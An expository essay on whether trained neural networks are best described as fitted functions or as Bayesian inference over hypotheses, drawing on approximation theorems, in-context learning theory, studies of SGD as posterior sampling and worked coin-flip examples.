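# Neural Networks as Function Approximators or as Probability Distributions over Hypotheses

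## The two descriptions and what they disagree about

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It turns input numbers into output numbers by multiplying, adding and applying simple nonlinear functions. People commonly describe a trained network in two ways. In the first, it is a function approximator, a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs. The weights determine the mapping, and training has fitted it to examples much as a statistician fits a curve to points. In the second, the network assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. Each hypothesis is a possible explanation of what produced the data, such as a rule, a task or a hidden state.

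One network could fit both descriptions, because a procedure for revising probabilities is itself a function from evidence to answers. People sometimes argue as if the descriptions were incompatible, but the unresolved dispute is about how a network gets from input to output, and what it will do with inputs unlike those in its training data.

### A network as a fitted curve

Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Shallow Neural Networks* (2024), which follow Simon Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning*, start from a network with one input, one output and ten weights:

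f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁·a(θ₁₀ + θ₁₁x) + φ₂·a(θ₂₀ + θ₂₁x) + φ₃·a(θ₃₀ + θ₃₁x)

The activation function a has to be nonlinear, because otherwise the graph of f would be a straight line. A popular choice leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With this choice, the graph of f is a chain of straight segments with up to three bends, one for each unit (each copy of a). Larger networks feed the outputs of one layer of units into the next. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes a network of depth n as n functions applied one after another.

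Training needs example pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and a loss, which is a number measuring how badly the network currently fits them. A common loss is the sum of squared differences between actual and desired outputs. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. After training, the weights are fixed and define one mapping from inputs to outputs.

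Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a version of the universal approximation theorem. They showed that, with enough units, a network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can match any continuous function to within any chosen error greater than zero, across the whole of any closed and bounded range of inputs.

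Sutherland's lecture notes *Universal Approximation* (2025) give an elementary proof for functions of one input. Suppose the target function is defined on the interval from 0 to 1, its slope never exceeds M, and an error of ε is tolerable. The proof divides the interval into steps of width ε/M, so the target changes by at most ε within each step. The network has one unit per step, which switches on at the step's left edge and is weighted by the target's change since the previous edge. The units add up to a staircase that equals the target at each left edge and differs from it by at most ε in between. With a maximum slope of 5 and an error of 0.01, 500 units are enough.

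This is a strong guarantee that an approximating network exists, but it establishes little else. Hornik and colleagues left open how many units a given accuracy requires. Sutherland notes that for arbitrary continuous functions, the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, whatever construction is used.

The larger gap concerns learning. In *Approximation Theory*, a lecture at MIT, Bernstein (2024) separates three questions: whether a network that fits the data exists, whether training can find it, and whether it does well on unseen data. The theorem settles only the first. Bernstein's example is a network that builds its curve out of narrow rectangles. When it is trained with a penalty on large weights, rectangles appear over the training points and the penalty flattens the curve everywhere else, so the network fits the training data but is useless on other inputs.

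The 1989 paper also shows that, with suitable units, a network with n hidden units can pass exactly through any n points. With one more unit, a network can fit all n training examples and also give any chosen value at a new input. So we cannot predict from universality alone what a particular trained network will output there. Bernstein points out that polynomials and Python programs are universal approximators too, and Sutherland adds decision trees. If networks generalise well, it must be because of which of the many fitting functions training picks out.

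### Probabilities over hypotheses

The second description starts from Bayes' rule, which Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives in its usual form:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

Here h is a hypothesis and D is the observed data. P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before observing the data, and P(h | D) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true. Dividing by P(D), the overall probability of the data, makes the posteriors sum to one.

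Suppose coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. Someone picks one at random, without revealing which, and flips it repeatedly. The coin's identity is a latent variable because it affects the data but is never observed. Each coin has a prior probability of 0.50. The first flip lands heads. The probability of picking coin A and getting heads is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40, and for coin B it is 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, so the posterior probability of coin A is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80.

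The Bayesian forecast for the next flip, called the posterior predictive, is the average of the two coins' forecasts, weighted by each coin's posterior probability: 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68. The posterior then serves as the prior for the following flip, and the calculation repeats.

| Flips so far | Probability of coin A | Forecast for heads next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| heads | 0.80 | 0.68 |
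| heads, heads | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| heads, heads, heads | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| heads, tails | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The forecast never passes 0.80, since even certainty about coin A leaves the flip itself random.

We can't tell from a single forecast whether it was made by weighing several hypotheses. Someone who considers only one coin, with a 68% chance of heads, also gives 0.68 after the first flip. If the next flip is heads, that person stays at 0.68, while the Bayesian who considers two coins moves to 0.76. Most tests of the Bayesian description therefore look at how predictions change as evidence accumulates.

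### Evidence inside the input

It is hard to see where evidence would enter the ten-weight network after training, but the idea is more natural for language models. Most of them are transformers, networks that take in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and combine information across positions through an operation called attention. At each position, attention compares a vector with vectors from other positions, turns the comparisons into weights, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. The basic training task is next-token prediction. In Chedid's example, a model given the words "The Earth revolves around the" should put high probability on "sun". Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

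Models with this training also show in-context learning, in which examples in the input change their predictions while the weights stay the same. If a prompt contains three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, a capable model continues with the French for the fourth. The examples are evidence about which task is under way.

Both descriptions can explain in-context learning. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) places their formulas side by side. In the first, the transformer is a function f(x, context), with the examples as another argument. In the second, the prediction is an average over hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability given the context. The paper treats the two as analogous, which is a weaker claim than that they are the same computation.

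The coins show how the two can coincide. Let d be the number of heads minus the number of tails. The Bayesian forecast is then

(0.8 × 4ᵈ + 0.2) / (4ᵈ + 1)

which is an ordinary function of the flips. A network that computes it exactly is a function approximator with no error, and its outputs are perfectly Bayesian. Yet it could get there in quite different ways. It might keep a running probability for each coin. It might count heads and tails and apply the formula. Or, if it only ever met sequences of up to ten flips, it might have memorised an answer for each of the 2,047 possible sequences, the empty one included. On those sequences no test of the outputs could separate the three. Give the network eleven heads and nine tails, and the first two methods still yield 0.76, while the memorised table has no entry.

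Theorems about expressive power do not settle which method a network uses. Transformers are also universal approximators in context, meaning they can approximate any continuous function of a context and a query. Kratsios and Furuya (2025) proved in *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* that plain feedforward networks with trainable activation functions have the same property, at least when the order of the context does not matter. They conclude that transformers' practical success probably comes from something else, such as inductive bias (a tendency to learn some functions rather than others) or more stable training. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer with random weights can be universal through its prompt alone, so a network's capacity is poor evidence of what it learned in training.

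### Where a distribution could sit

Claims that networks "are Bayesian" often run together three locations for the probabilities.

The hypotheses can be whole networks, each with a different setting of the weights, and the evidence is then the training set. Many settings fit the same training data, and a Bayesian statistician would assign each one a posterior probability. An ordinary training run produces one setting, so a single network does not contain this distribution. Researchers can ask whether many training runs from different random starts produce each kind of function about as often as expected from its posterior probability.

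The activity produced by a single input can also encode a distribution over hypotheses. The weights stay fixed, the evidence is the input so far, and the hypotheses are about what generated that input. After reading two heads, for example, a network might encode probabilities of 0.94 for coin A and 0.06 for coin B in its intermediate activity. A posterior over a latent variable given the input so far is called a belief state. Researchers look for belief states by training simple probes on a network's internal activity.

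A model can also state probabilities in words. Asked which coin is in use, a chatbot may answer that one coin has a 94 percent probability. That figure could be right because the problem resembles a textbook exercise in the training data. It could also be wrong even though the model's activity encodes the correct posterior, if the steps that turn activity into words use it poorly. Chedid makes a similar distinction within the network, noting that even a representation that keeps all the relevant information gives good predictions only if the output stage uses it correctly.

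Next-token probabilities are a distribution over symbols, not over hypotheses. If they shift as Bayes' rule requires, that is indirect evidence that the network's activity represents a distribution over hypotheses, but it tells us nothing about a distribution over weights.

### Who holds which view

Textbooks use the curve-fitting description, and the programmer Zack M. Davis defends it in a lively essay, *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* (2024). The long phrase in the title is Davis's deadpan name for deep neural networks. His example is the 2013 system that learned to play Atari games. An older method kept a table with the value of every action in every situation, which doesn't work when situations vary continuously. The new system replaced the table with a network that approximates the same values. Davis thinks this account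 differs importantly from one about evolving digital brains.

Davis argues against the picture of a network as a trained animal that might turn on its owners. The essay does not discuss the Bayesian description, so it is not an argument against it. Davis also grants that functions are so general that a function approximator could in principle implement an agent. By the same reasoning, it could implement Bayes' rule.

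Several readers objected that the label leaves out too much. One asked, "how is the function computed?", and suggested that a network good at chess probably looks ahead in some sense, which a description of its inputs and outputs would miss. Another complained that anything can be called "just" a function, so the label explains nothing. That seems right about the label alone, but less fair to the essay, whose main point is that people should look at the training data.

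A third reply bears more directly on generalisation. Davis suggests that very large networks do well on new inputs because they have room for algorithmically simpler functions that fit the examples. The commenter asks what "simple" means here. In one problem the answer is whether a few fixed bits of the input contain an odd number of ones, with occasional errors added. A tiny circuit computes it, yet networks struggle badly to learn it. Predicting the shape of a protein looks far messier, and networks learn that well. Without a notion of simplicity that puts these two the right way round, the curve-fitting description says little about new inputs. (Some researchers answer with a picture of deep learning as program synthesis, a search for short programs that fit the data.)

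The Bayesian side makes more specific claims. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) say that the structure next-token training builds into a model's internal activity is "the meta-dynamics of belief updating over hidden states of the data-generating process". Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, make a more guarded claim in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They describe "a parallelized version of partial Bayesian inference shaped by architectural constraints". On that account, a transformer handles many positions at once, which limits how closely it can follow the step-by-step rule for updating beliefs.

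*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) is the most explicit about what it does and does not claim. Its central claim is that small transformers, on tasks with a known correct answer, output the posterior predictive over the task's latent variables. It disclaims any posterior over weights and describes the central claim as a statement about "the input-output function the transformer computes", which is the language of function approximation. The strongest Bayesian claim in this group is therefore about *which* function training approximates, and defenders of curve fitting can accept it without changing their view.

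The two descriptions disagree once each makes stronger claims. On the stronger curve-fitting view, the network should give good answers near its training examples, but nothing is predicted about inputs further away. Someone who holds the stronger Bayesian view expects the forecasts to keep following Bayes' rule on evidence the network never saw in training, and may also expect to find the posterior in the network's activity. The Bayesian view is hard to test if the investigator can choose the prior after seeing the outputs, because many patterns of prediction can then be made to look like correct updating. The coin example avoids this problem because whoever set up the game fixed the prior at 0.50 before the first flip.

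## What the theorems prove and what they leave open

A theorem connects ordinary training with Bayes' rule. Under certain conditions, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the posterior predictive, so successful training should push a network towards Bayesian forecasts. The theorem applies to hypotheses about what produced the current input, not to distributions over weights or to probabilities expressed in a model's text output.

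### The predictor with the lowest loss

Suppose someone draws a task h with prior probability P(h). The task produces some data c, the context, and then an outcome y. A predictor receives c and gives each possible outcome a probability q(y | c). Its loss is −log q(y | c), which is large when the predictor gave the actual outcome a low probability. The average over many draws is the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training language models.

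Now fix one context c. Across all the draws that produce it, outcome y occurs with frequency

p(y | c) = Σₕ P(y | h, c) × P(h | c)

The right-hand side is the posterior predictive. The predictor's average loss on this context is

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

where the sums run over outcomes. The first term on the right does not depend on the predictor. The second is never negative. Since log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, Σ p log(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p, which is at most zero. It equals zero only when q = p. So the lowest loss on this context comes from forecasting the posterior predictive, and the same argument works for every other context.

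In the coin game, the ideal forecast after one head is 0.68, and its average loss is 0.904 bits. Someone who is certain that it is coin A, and so forecasts 0.80, has an average loss of 0.962 bits.

In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues credit the first proof to Aitchison in 1975. The proof does not use any neural network theory. Agarwal and colleagues prove a version for labelled examples, and they stress that the result identifies the best function without showing that any particular architecture can represent or learn it.

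The theorems in effect assume unlimited training data, because the expected loss covers every draw the prior could produce, and unlimited capacity, because the predictor can be any function. Binz and colleagues illustrate the effect of limited capacity with a network that Dasgupta and colleagues trained on a range of probability problems. It had a single hidden unit and reproduced human errors such as neglecting prior probabilities. Training also has to find the minimum of the expected loss. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees this, though they report that networks often come close in practice.

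The theorem's most important condition for the dispute between the two descriptions is that contexts come from the training distribution. A context that never occurs in training adds nothing to the loss, so the theorem does not constrain the forecast there. If training games stop at ten flips, the memorised table and a network that can apply Bayes' rule to a sequence of any length both reach the minimum loss exactly.

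The prior also comes from the training data. If coin A appeared in 90 percent of training games, the ideal network gives it a probability of 0.69 after a single tail, even in a game where the coins are equally likely and the correct probability is 0.20.

### Text as a mixture of concepts

Ordinary text is not drawn from a known prior over tasks, so *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) uses a simplified model of text. Each document has a latent concept, such as the usual layout of a Wikipedia biography, which gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. Predicting the next word well then depends on inferring which concept the document probably has.

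"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" gives an example prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The posterior predictive distribution for the completion averages over concepts.

After n examples, the likelihood of a wrong concept relative to the right one is exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles below zero, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. If each example halves its odds, for instance, ten examples cut them by a factor of about 1,000. As the wrong concepts lose weight, the weighted average of the forecasts approaches the right concept's forecast.

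Such prompts are unlike the training text. Biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples are improbable and could mislead the inference. Xie and colleagues prove that the inference still identifies the right concept if, for every rival concept, the evidence within each example exceeds an allowance for error at the joins. They measure this evidence by the KL divergence (the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the right concept), summed over the example's tokens, so longer examples help. If some rivals are too similar to the right concept to meet this condition, then under further assumptions the extra error still falls roughly in inverse proportion to example length.

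The proof also requires the prompt's concept to be among those behind the training text, and the separator between examples must not be much more typical of one concept than another. The biggest assumption is that the model reproduces the training distribution exactly, which makes its forecasts posterior predictives by definition. The theorem is therefore a result about the text, showing that exact conditional probabilities for text of this kind give the right answer to unusual prompts. The guarantee covers only the most probable answer, and only in the limit of many examples.

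Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text generated from a mixture of five concepts. Accuracy on prompts rose with the number and length of the examples, but stayed flat when the training text had only one concept. In-context learning failed for concepts outside the mixture.

One of their comparisons shows that the training loss can constrain behaviour on prompts only loosely. With a vocabulary of 50 symbols, a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older network that processes a sequence one token at a time) had similar losses on held-out text, 1.33 and 1.35, but the transformer answered 81 percent of prompts correctly and the LSTM 96 percent. Prompts like these are so improbable under the training distribution that two networks can differ greatly on them with almost no difference in loss.

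Later theorems relax some of the assumptions. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues allows for imperfect pretraining. One part of the average error then shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of examples. The other part equals the pretraining error, which extra examples do not remove.

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes another result that bounds the error by log(N)/τ for a mixture of N components and a context of length τ. A bound of this form might follow from Bayesian averaging. If N hypotheses start out equally probable, the Bayesian average gives any data at least 1/N of the probability that the best hypothesis gives it, so its total loss is at most log N higher, or log(N)/τ per observation. With two coins, not knowing which one is in use adds at most one bit to the total loss, however many times the coin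 is tossed.

### Learning the answers to Bayesian calculations

*Amortised inference* means training a network to output the result of a Bayesian calculation. Most of the computation happens during training, and each later answer takes a single pass through the network.

Binz and colleagues give the example of predicting the length of an insect from a new species. Species' average lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If the first three insects measure 16, 12 and 15 cm, Bayes' rule gives a prediction of 13.8 cm for the next one, with a standard deviation of 2.3 cm.

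To train the network, a program repeatedly draws a species, draws some lengths, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability the network assigns to the next length. Nobody has to write Bayes' rule into the network, or even write down the prior, as long as samples are available. After training, the weights stay fixed. Binz and colleagues write, "we teach a general-purpose function approximator to do this inference".

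So amortised inference fits both descriptions, and it leaves open whether the network computes a posterior over the species' average as an intermediate step. For three measurements, the ideal central forecast is about 1.29 plus 0.29 times their sum, and a network could learn that linear formula without computing the posterior.

### The ideal coin predictor as a single unit

In the coin game the two descriptions are even harder to separate. Each head multiplies the odds on coin A by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each tail divides them by 4. With d more heads than tails, the odds are therefore 4ᵈ to 1, and the earlier formula for the ideal forecast can be rewritten:

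(0.8 × 4ᵈ + 0.2) / (4ᵈ + 1) = 0.5 + 0.3 × tanh(0.693d)

The function tanh is S-shaped and has long been a common choice of activation, and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The right-hand side is a neural network with one input, one hidden unit and three constants. Someone could fit it to a record of past games without knowing Bayes' rule.

But the hidden unit's output, tanh(0.693d), is exactly the posterior probability of coin A minus that of coin B, so a defender of the Bayesian description can call that unit a representation of the posterior. I don't see what further fact about this network would show that either side is wrong.

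The theorem holds even if there is no hidden coin. A machine with no coins could keep a tally of d and produce heads with the probability that the formula gives. It would generate every sequence with the same probability as the two-coin game, so the same predictor would have the lowest loss. Accurate forecasts alone therefore do not show that a network represents the hypotheses a researcher has in mind.

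### A description true of every transformer

In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Coppola (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a much broader claim, that every layer of a transformer with sigmoid activations performs one round of "weighted" belief propagation on some graph. (The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.) The result holds for any transformer weights, including random ones. A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain statements, with links between those that bear on one another. Belief propagation updates the network by having each node repeatedly combine its neighbours' probabilities into a new probability of its own.

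The proof builds the graph out of the network. Token positions become nodes, attention supplies the links, and the remaining weights fix how a node combines two incoming probabilities, m₀ and m₁:

new probability = σ(w₀ × logit(m₀) + w₁ × logit(m₁) + b)

The logit of m is the logarithm of the odds, m/(1 − m). With w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0, this is Bayes' rule for two independent pieces of evidence and an even prior, and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 combine to give 0.73. If w₀ is 3 instead, the first piece of evidence counts three times and the result is 0.98. Counting evidence three times would normally be a mistake, but the calculation is still weighted belief propagation.

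Coppola calls the proof "definitional" and anticipates the objection that it is trivial. Coppola argues that the match between the two computations is informative because nobody designed the transformer to do belief propagation. It may be informative as a translation between vocabularies. But the description fits trained and random networks equally well, so it cannot explain why training improves forecasts or why one trained network generalises better than another. The graph also need not correspond to anything in the data.

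Coppola's narrower results are more informative because they distinguish between networks. Suitable weights give exact posteriors on graphs without loops, and in Coppola's setting a sigmoid transformer can give exact posteriors only if w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0. Coppola also trained a small transformer on 18,000 random graphs, and its average error on 2,000 new ones was below 0.001. That network replaced the sigmoid with a function that sets negative numbers to zero, and Coppola accepts that its internal activity need not match belief propagation.

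### Behaving as if Bayesian

Philosophers and psychologists have argued for years about a similar problem with Bayesian models of the mind. Rescorla's *Bayesian Models of the Mind* adapts an example from Dennett. We could "explain" why a lectern stays put by saying that it wants to be in the best place in the universe and is confident that it is already there, but this would add nothing to the explanation from physics.

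According to Rescorla, the best Bayesian models of perception each explain many illusions and predict their size. He takes a realist view, on which this success is a reason to believe that brains contain priors and posteriors, and that these cause what people perceive. On the opposing, instrumentalist view, brains only behave as if they contained priors and posteriors.

Block, whom Rescorla quotes, supports the instrumentalist side with an experiment on pea plants. Each plant had roots in two pots with the same average level of nutrients, steady in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when nutrients were plentiful and more in the variable pot when they were scarce. A sensible gambler would do much the same, but the plants presumably don't represent probabilities. Rescorla replies that nobody has offered a detailed Bayesian model of the plants, and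 that nobody has offered a non-Bayesian model of perception that does as well as the Bayesian ones.

Zednik and Jäkel (2014), in *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?*, use David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how physical parts carry out the algorithm. Infinitely many algorithms compute any given function, so a Bayesian account of what a system computes leaves its algorithm open. Bayes' rule could therefore describe the problem while curve fitting describes how the system solves it, but this division does not tell us what happens on unfamiliar inputs.

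In *Representations of uncertainty*, Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021) give practical reasons to represent a posterior, even though the best action is a function of the observations and a system could compute it without one. A system that has a posterior can reuse it when the task changes, or combine it with new evidence. Without one, they argue, a system that accumulates evidence needs access to the whole history of observations at once, which is a serious burden for a brain. This argument carries less weight for language models, because a transformer can attend to all the earlier tokens in its context.

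Rescorla's other main argument is about changes of prior. When the range of distances in an experiment changes, people's estimates shift towards the new average, even with almost no feedback. Realists can explain this as a change in the prior, whereas a mere imitation of Bayes' rule gives no reason to expect it. Block answers that whatever imitates a prior might also imitate a change of prior. This is plausible for neural networks, because if the training games used many different mixtures of coins, the lowest-loss predictor adapts to the mixture it is given, and a fitted curve could do the same. Rescorla's argument is stronger when training included no such changes.

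In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, Xue and Rahnev propose testing the narrower claim that the algorithm itself applies Bayes' rule. Some amortised systems don't meet this standard, even though their designers meant them to be Bayesian. When rival models give identical outputs, Xue and Rahnev recommend varying more conditions until the outputs differ, for example by crossing four priors with four reward schemes and four levels of visual contrast.

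### Four things to show

Researchers can test the strong Bayesian claim more directly in neural networks than in brains, because they can read and alter every internal value of a network. The claim needs four kinds of evidence.

1. The outputs match the posterior predictive, under a prior that the investigator fixed in advance. The comparison should cover the whole distribution, since, as Agarwal and colleagues note, different distributions can have the same entropy (a measure of how uncertain a forecast is). A memorised table can pass this test.

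2. The network's activity encodes the posterior. With two coins this is almost automatic, because the forecast reveals the posterior. Suppose instead that there is a third, fair coin and that all three are equally likely. The forecast is 0.50 before any flips and 0.50 again after five heads and five tails, but by then the fair coin's probability has risen from 0.33 to 0.82. One more head should move the forecast to 0.53, whereas a head on the very first flip should move it to 0.62. Investigators need cases like this, where equal forecasts go with different posteriors.

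3. The network uses the posterior that it encodes. A probe can pick up information that plays no part in producing the output, or reconstruct the posterior from simple counts of heads and tails. A better test is to alter the encoded posterior directly and check whether the forecast moves by the amount that Bayes' rule requires.

4. The match survives unfamiliar evidence, such as longer sequences or new combinations of prior and data. Psychologists have tried this with people. *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* describes an experiment in which participants learned a new prior alongside one level of sensory uncertainty, then faced another level that they had practised only with the old prior. They immediately gave the evidence a different weight, without feedback. Transfer can also be partial: *Are we really Bayesian?* reports that people's transfer of knowledge is sub-optimal.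 A network that fails such a test may still have reached the lowest possible training loss, because the theorem places no constraint on contexts that never occur in training.

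## Whether training from scratch samples from a posterior

A single training run could behave like a random draw from a posterior over weights, even though it doesn't compute that posterior. Bayes' rule would then predict how often repeated training runs find each function.

### A prior over functions

A network with randomly drawn weights computes some function even before training. Random draws therefore define a prior over functions, in which a function's probability is the share of draws that produce it.

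We can work out this prior exactly for a network with a single unit. The unit gives an input x the label 1 if wx + b is above zero, and the label 0 otherwise. Suppose the only possible inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and that w and b are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the training set, the inputs −1 and 0 both have the label 1.

| Labels for −1, 0 and 1 | Prior | Posterior |
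|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 or 0, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 each | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prior over functions is uneven here, even though nobody chose to prefer some functions over others. Each constant labelling takes up twice as much weight space as each labelling that switches once, and no weights produce a labelling that switches twice.

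The evidence rules out every function that contradicts a training example, and the survivors keep their relative probabilities. For any function f that fits the training set S,

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. The posterior predictive gives the third input a 67 percent chance of label 1. If all eight labellings had been equally likely to begin with, the chance would be 50 percent, and the training set would tell us nothing about the third input.

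Suppose instead that gradient descent trains the unit, with σ(wx + b) as its probability for label 1. Training starts from the same random w and b and reduces the cross-entropy loss in tiny steps until the unit gets both examples right. About 55 percent of runs then give the third input the label 1, compared with 67 percent under the posterior. The share is lower because the example at −1 pushes w down during training, and a low w favours label 0 for the third input.

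### How often training finds each function

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes Langevin dynamics, a kind of training that adds random noise to every step of gradient descent and would sample the posterior exactly. In the limit of infinite time, it visits each setting of the weights with probability proportional to exp(−C/T), where C is the total loss, including a penalty on large weights, and T is the strength of the noise. This distribution is the posterior when T = 1.

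Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is noisy because it estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. The noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and training stops after a finite time, so only experiments can show how close SGD comes to sampling from the posterior.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained a network a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images from the MNIST collection. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Each run started from new random weights and stopped once the network classified every training image correctly. The researchers then recorded its answers on 100 test images and counted networks with the same 100 answers as the same function, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. To estimate the posterior, they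 drew another million samples from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that matches random networks of this kind exactly if the layers are infinitely wide.

The frequencies agreed closely. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the posterior samples. For each method, a few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the posterior. Agreement was also good on photographs of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and with several other architectures and variants of SGD.

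Although there are 10³⁰ possible functions, much of this agreement can be described more simply. Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a function is close to a product of 100 factors, one for each image. Two methods with the same error probability on each image will therefore give each function about the same probability. The result is still substantial, because the Gaussian process calculation involves no gradient descent.

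The results also clearly departed from the posterior in some ways. Batch size affected the outcome of training, although it plays no part in the posterior. With cross-entropy loss and Adam, a common variant of SGD, the average test error was 1.13 percent for batches of 32 images and 2.67 percent for batches of 512. Taking steps four times as large reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14 percent. With squared-error loss, larger batches improved the results instead.

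The match largely disappeared when the researchers randomised 20 percent of the training labels. The functions that both methods found still held 99.3 percent of the posterior probability but accounted for only 24.3 percent of the training runs. Average test error was 13.4 percent for the trained networks and 5.8 percent for the posterior.

Mingard and colleagues suggest an explanation for both the agreement and its failure. If a function occupies a large share of weight space, training will usually also reach it from a large region of starting points. With clean labels, the shares differ by many orders of magnitude, so other influences on training can hardly change which functions dominate. Random labels make these differences smaller, so the details of the optimiser matter more. The one-unit network fits this account, since the shares of the two surviving functions differ only by a factor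 of two and gradient descent removes most of the preference for the larger one.

### A preference for simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, investigated which functions the prior favours. They used functions that assign 0 or 1 to every string of seven bits. There are 128 such strings, so each function can be written as a list of 128 bits, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. They measured a function's complexity by how much a standard compression method could shorten its list.

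In 100 million random draws of the weights, the probability of an individual function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, so the two trends nearly cancelled, and a random network was about as likely to compute one of the few simple functions as one of the many complex ones. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), reports that the preference for simple functions exactly counteracts the growth in the number of functions.

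Earlier researchers had found similar preferences but could not easily vary them to see whether they mattered. This study used tanh, an activation function for which larger random weights weaken the preference for simplicity. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker preference made considerably more errors on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions fitting the training data did no better than chance.

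Even the weakened prior made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but that was too little to outweigh the number of complex functions.

Larger initial weights also change where training starts, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the prior. But the researchers also multiplied the prior by a likelihood based on how often functions of each complexity would fit a training set. The product predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that SGD found for both kinds of network.

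### One network is at most one draw

In the one-unit example, the posterior gives the third input a 67 percent chance of label 1. A trained network computes only one of the two surviving functions. It may attach a confidence to its label, but that confidence comes from one setting of the weights and need not match the share of surviving settings that give the same label. Even if training sampled the posterior perfectly, one network would be only one sample, so we couldn't determine the posterior from it.

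An ensemble averages the forecasts of several networks trained from different random starts. If every run were a fair draw from the posterior, this average would approach the posterior predictive as the ensemble grew. Real ensembles do not achieve this. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that each member is a single point in weight space, so the ensemble does not capture the spread of good settings around each member. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, say that ensembles are valid approximations to the posterior only in special cases.

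### Samples from the posteriors of real networks

To check an ensemble against the posterior, researchers need samples that don't come from ordinary training. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over a landscape defined by the posterior. Given unlimited time, the particle's positions would be exact samples from the posterior. They ran it on 512 specialised processors for a 20-layer image classifier and kept 720 samples from three separate chains. This took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

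The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on corrupted versions of the test photographs. "Agreement" is the share of uncorrupted test photographs on which a method's top answer matched that of the Monte Carlo average. In the first row, the researchers compared one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Agreement |
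|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo samples | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| One network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |

A single draw from the posterior should differ from an average over many, so the low agreement for one network does not show that training fails to sample the posterior. The ensemble is a better test, because if its members were fair draws, it should match the Monte Carlo average about as well as a separate chain does. It came fairly close on ordinary images, but on corrupted ones its agreement was 79 percent, against 86 percent for a separate chain. This suggests that ensembles are closest to the posterior when the test data are similar to the training data.

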